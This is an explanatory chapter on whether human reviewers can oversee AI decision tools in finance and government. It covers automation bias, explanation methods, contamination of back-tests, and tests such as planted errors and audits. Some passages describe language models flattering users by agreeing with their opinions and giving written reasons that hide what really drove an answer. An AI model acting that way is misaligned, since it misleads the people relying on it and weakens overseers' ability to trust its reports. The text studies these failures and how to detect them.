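Automation bias is clearest when researchers deliberately supply wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI misjudged mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. A more accurate system can make automation bias worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, and those with the better AI took less care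 and performed worse than those with a deliberately flawed one.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which weakens the case for relying on human reviewers to catch bad decisions.

A reviewer can also make customers trust advice more without improving it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. Bankers who had the final say changed the AI's advice without making it better or worse on average, but customers followed it more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier investments. A follow-up experiment traced this mainly to emotional trust, not to a belief that the advice was better. The customers gained because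 the advice was good. If it had been bad, the banker's involvement would probably have led them to lose more.

### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input moved a model's output. Shapley values, which many British financial firms use, are one kind. The European experiment used another, LIME, which makes many small changes to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that low income counted strongly against a loan applicant and a good interview slightly in favour. It only approximates what the model does near that case.

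Another option is a model simple enough to read. For example, a screening tool might add three points for a fraud conviction, two for an auditor's resignation and one for a late annual report, and warn staff at four points. An analyst can recalculate the score by hand and see that a company with five points would drop to three if the auditor had not in fact resigned. This explanation is much better than an approximation because it is the actual rule. But a points system can't extract facts from a newspaper article, so a person or another system has to supply them.

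A language model can also explain its answer in plain words, but it generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, so the reasons it gives may not match what led to the answer. Training can add to the problem. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains that developers often train models to produce answers that human evaluators like, and cites research showing that models tend to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. If a manager writes "I think we should sell, what do you think?", the model may agree and then list plausible financial reasons.

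A firm can test whether a model's written reasons leave out something that affected its recommendation. It gives the model the same company's file 100 times with the manager's opinion and 100 times without it. If the model recommends selling 70 times with the opinion and 30 times without, the opinion affected the recommendation. If none of the written reasons mentions the opinion, they omit something important. The firm can also test the reasons the model does give. If the model cites high debt, the firm can halve the debt figure and check whether the recommendation changes.

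These tests are worth repeating whenever the supplier updates the model. A pass shows only that the reasons held up for the changes the firm tried, and something the firm didn't vary may have influenced the model.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

A fluent explanation from an AI can persuade people without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 proposed innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw its written rationale. The recommendations came from GPT-4, according to *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone. Screeners who saw the rationales followed the AI more often than those who saw only its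 recommendations, but did not make better decisions. The rationales may also have led screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

Explanations worked better at an Asian microloan company. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that loan evaluators made better decisions when they had both the machine's explanations and plenty of information about the borrower. In a later field experiment, which Lu described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), seeing the main factors behind a recommendation didn't make evaluators overrule the algorithm much more often, but it helped them choose better when to do so. It helped by exposing contradictions, such as a model approving a loan when most of the factors it listed pointed to default. Decisions were worse among evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often.

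The difference probably arose because the loan evaluators had something to check the explanation against. The innovation screeners were given a persuasive argument about a question with no clear answer, and a board reading an AI's case for an acquisition is closer to their position.

The large reviews seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, but in a 2026 review, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them. The newer result doesn't prove that explanations help people find errors. If an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, including empty but convincing prose. To test whether explanations help people find errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI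 is wrong and compare how many of its mistakes people catch with and without an explanation.

### When a language model is the investment analyst

A reviewer who reads investment recommendations one at a time can't detect some biases in the language model that produced them. The model may favour large companies or certain sectors because its training text praised them more often. Each recommendation can look reasonable even if the model would have rated a small mining company with the same accounts lower. A firm can test for this by giving the model identical figures and changing only the company's name, size or industry. If the model recommends buying the "technology" company 60 times out of 100 and the "mining" company 40 times, the label is affecting its recommendations. Some of that gap may be justified, since industries carry different risks, but the firm should decide that for itself.

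The other problem concerns back-tests, which measure how a strategy would have performed in the past. If a firm asks a model trained on text up to 2025 to choose shares using only news from January 2020, its training text may already cover the pandemic that followed and which companies did well in it. The model's choices could look good for that reason alone, and an instruction to ignore later events can't remove them from its training. Hiding company names helps only if the model can't identify a company from its products or accounts.

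The cleanest test uses dates after the training data end. A new model then has a record of perhaps only a few months, in which luck can easily outweigh skill. A reviewer who approves a strategy because of a ten-year back-test may therefore be relying on weak evidence.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies do harm because they let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would rely mainly on oversight of the institutions that use algorithms. According to a Ford School (2025) summary of his comments to the *Financial Times*, he doubts human oversight partly because overseers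 have many cases and a tight schedule.

Niu argues that when approving a polished draft takes less effort than going back to the underlying documents, a busy official will reasonably approve it. DOGE's cancellation of the humanities grants was an extreme case, with no meaningful review.

The main reply is that poor results come from poorly designed review. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that oversight can create an illusion of control, but argue that checking single outputs is only one part of oversight. At a fund, for example, an analyst might check today's warnings, a developer might look for patterns in a month of mistakes, and a compliance officer might have the power to order changes to the tool. Gaube and colleagues judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe.

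Green is right about any rule that requires only that a person be present. The Chinese loan officers show that his pessimism goes too far as a general claim, but they had half an hour per case and could question the borrower. Gaube and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Until they do, an organisation that relies on human review should have to show that its own reviewers catch mistakes.

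### Four ways to test the review

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measurable signs of whether a reviewer is really reviewing. Several would work for the employee with 200 warnings a day.

A reviewer can record her own view before seeing the AI's. But if she sees only companies that the tool has flagged, she already knows its verdict. The firm could instead give her ten companies a day, five flagged and five not, without saying which are which. At 12 minutes each, these would take two hours and leave less than two minutes for each of the other 195 warnings. The firm would need more staff or fewer warnings, but it would also learn about problems the tool missed.

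A firm can estimate how often a reviewer catches the tool's errors by planting known ones. If it adds two false warnings a day, it has 40 after 20 working days. If she catches 24, her catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The planted errors must resemble the tool's real ones, or she will learn to spot the fakes. The firm also has to remove them before anybody trades on them, or it could repeat Knight Capital's mistake with test data.

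In a random audit, a second analyst fully investigates five finished cases a day, chosen at random. If eight of the 100 cases audited in a month turn out to be wrong, the error rate across all finished cases is probably between 4% and 15%. This measures the tool and the reviewer together, which is what matters to the companies and clients affected. The audit works only if the second analyst starts from the original documents, not the reviewer's notes.

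A low override rate can show that a reviewer is missing errors. If audits show that 10% of a tool's warnings are wrong and she rejects only 1%, she is missing at least nine in ten of the errors. But a reviewer who rejects 10% isn't necessarily catching them, because all the warnings she rejects could be correct. Setting a target for the override rate would make it useless as a measure, because she could meet the target by rejecting warnings at random.

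Planted errors and random audits seem the most valuable, because they measure whether she is right, not just whether she disagrees. None of the four helps unless somebody acts on the results. If she catches 60% of planted errors when rushed and 90% when given 12 minutes, the firm has to pay for the extra time, accept the mistakes, or limit what the software may do. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, treats setting an AI agent's task and permissions in advance as oversight, alongside live monitoring and later audits, and finds that each has limits.

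These methods suit decisions that firms make hundreds of times. A board that buys one power station a year makes too few decisions to measure how often it catches bad ones, and planting a false figure in the papers for a real purchase would be reckless. The board can still have directors make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's, as Samruk-Kazyna's board could, and practise on past deals whose results are known.

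### What records can show afterwards

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, such as its inputs and outputs, from records *about* it, such as test results and the reasons for buying it. An investigator needs both, because the log may show that the tool missed a case of fraud, but only the test results would show that the firm already knew the tool was poor at reading Turkish newspapers.

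Software can log inputs, outputs and times automatically, but people have to enter their own reasons for a decision. Many will write just "reviewed, agree" if they have only 2.4 minutes. Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners also found that some employees resist record-keeping. Their resistance is understandable if the records might later be used to blame them for a workload they didn't choose.

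An investigator with a complete log can replay a decision and still not know whether it was a good one. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, below the 0.75 that would trigger a review. If the payment proves fraudulent, replaying the decision will produce 0.72 again. The investigator still has to work out whether the score was too low or the threshold too high, which requires knowing why the firm chose 0.75.

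Solozobov also points out that real and ceremonial overrides look the same in a log. So do careful and careless approvals, except in extreme cases. A reviewer who approved a 20-page file nine seconds after opening it didn't read it, but if she took 12 minutes, she may have read it or been doing something else. Her results on planted errors from the same month would be better evidence of how carefully she was working.

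A language model's saved reasons do not show what caused its answer. If the firm also kept the full input and can still run the same version of the model, an investigator can remove an item from the input, such as a newspaper article or a manager's opinion, and see whether the answer changes. If the supplier has retired that version, the investigator can only judge whether the reasons sound plausible, a kind of check people do badly.
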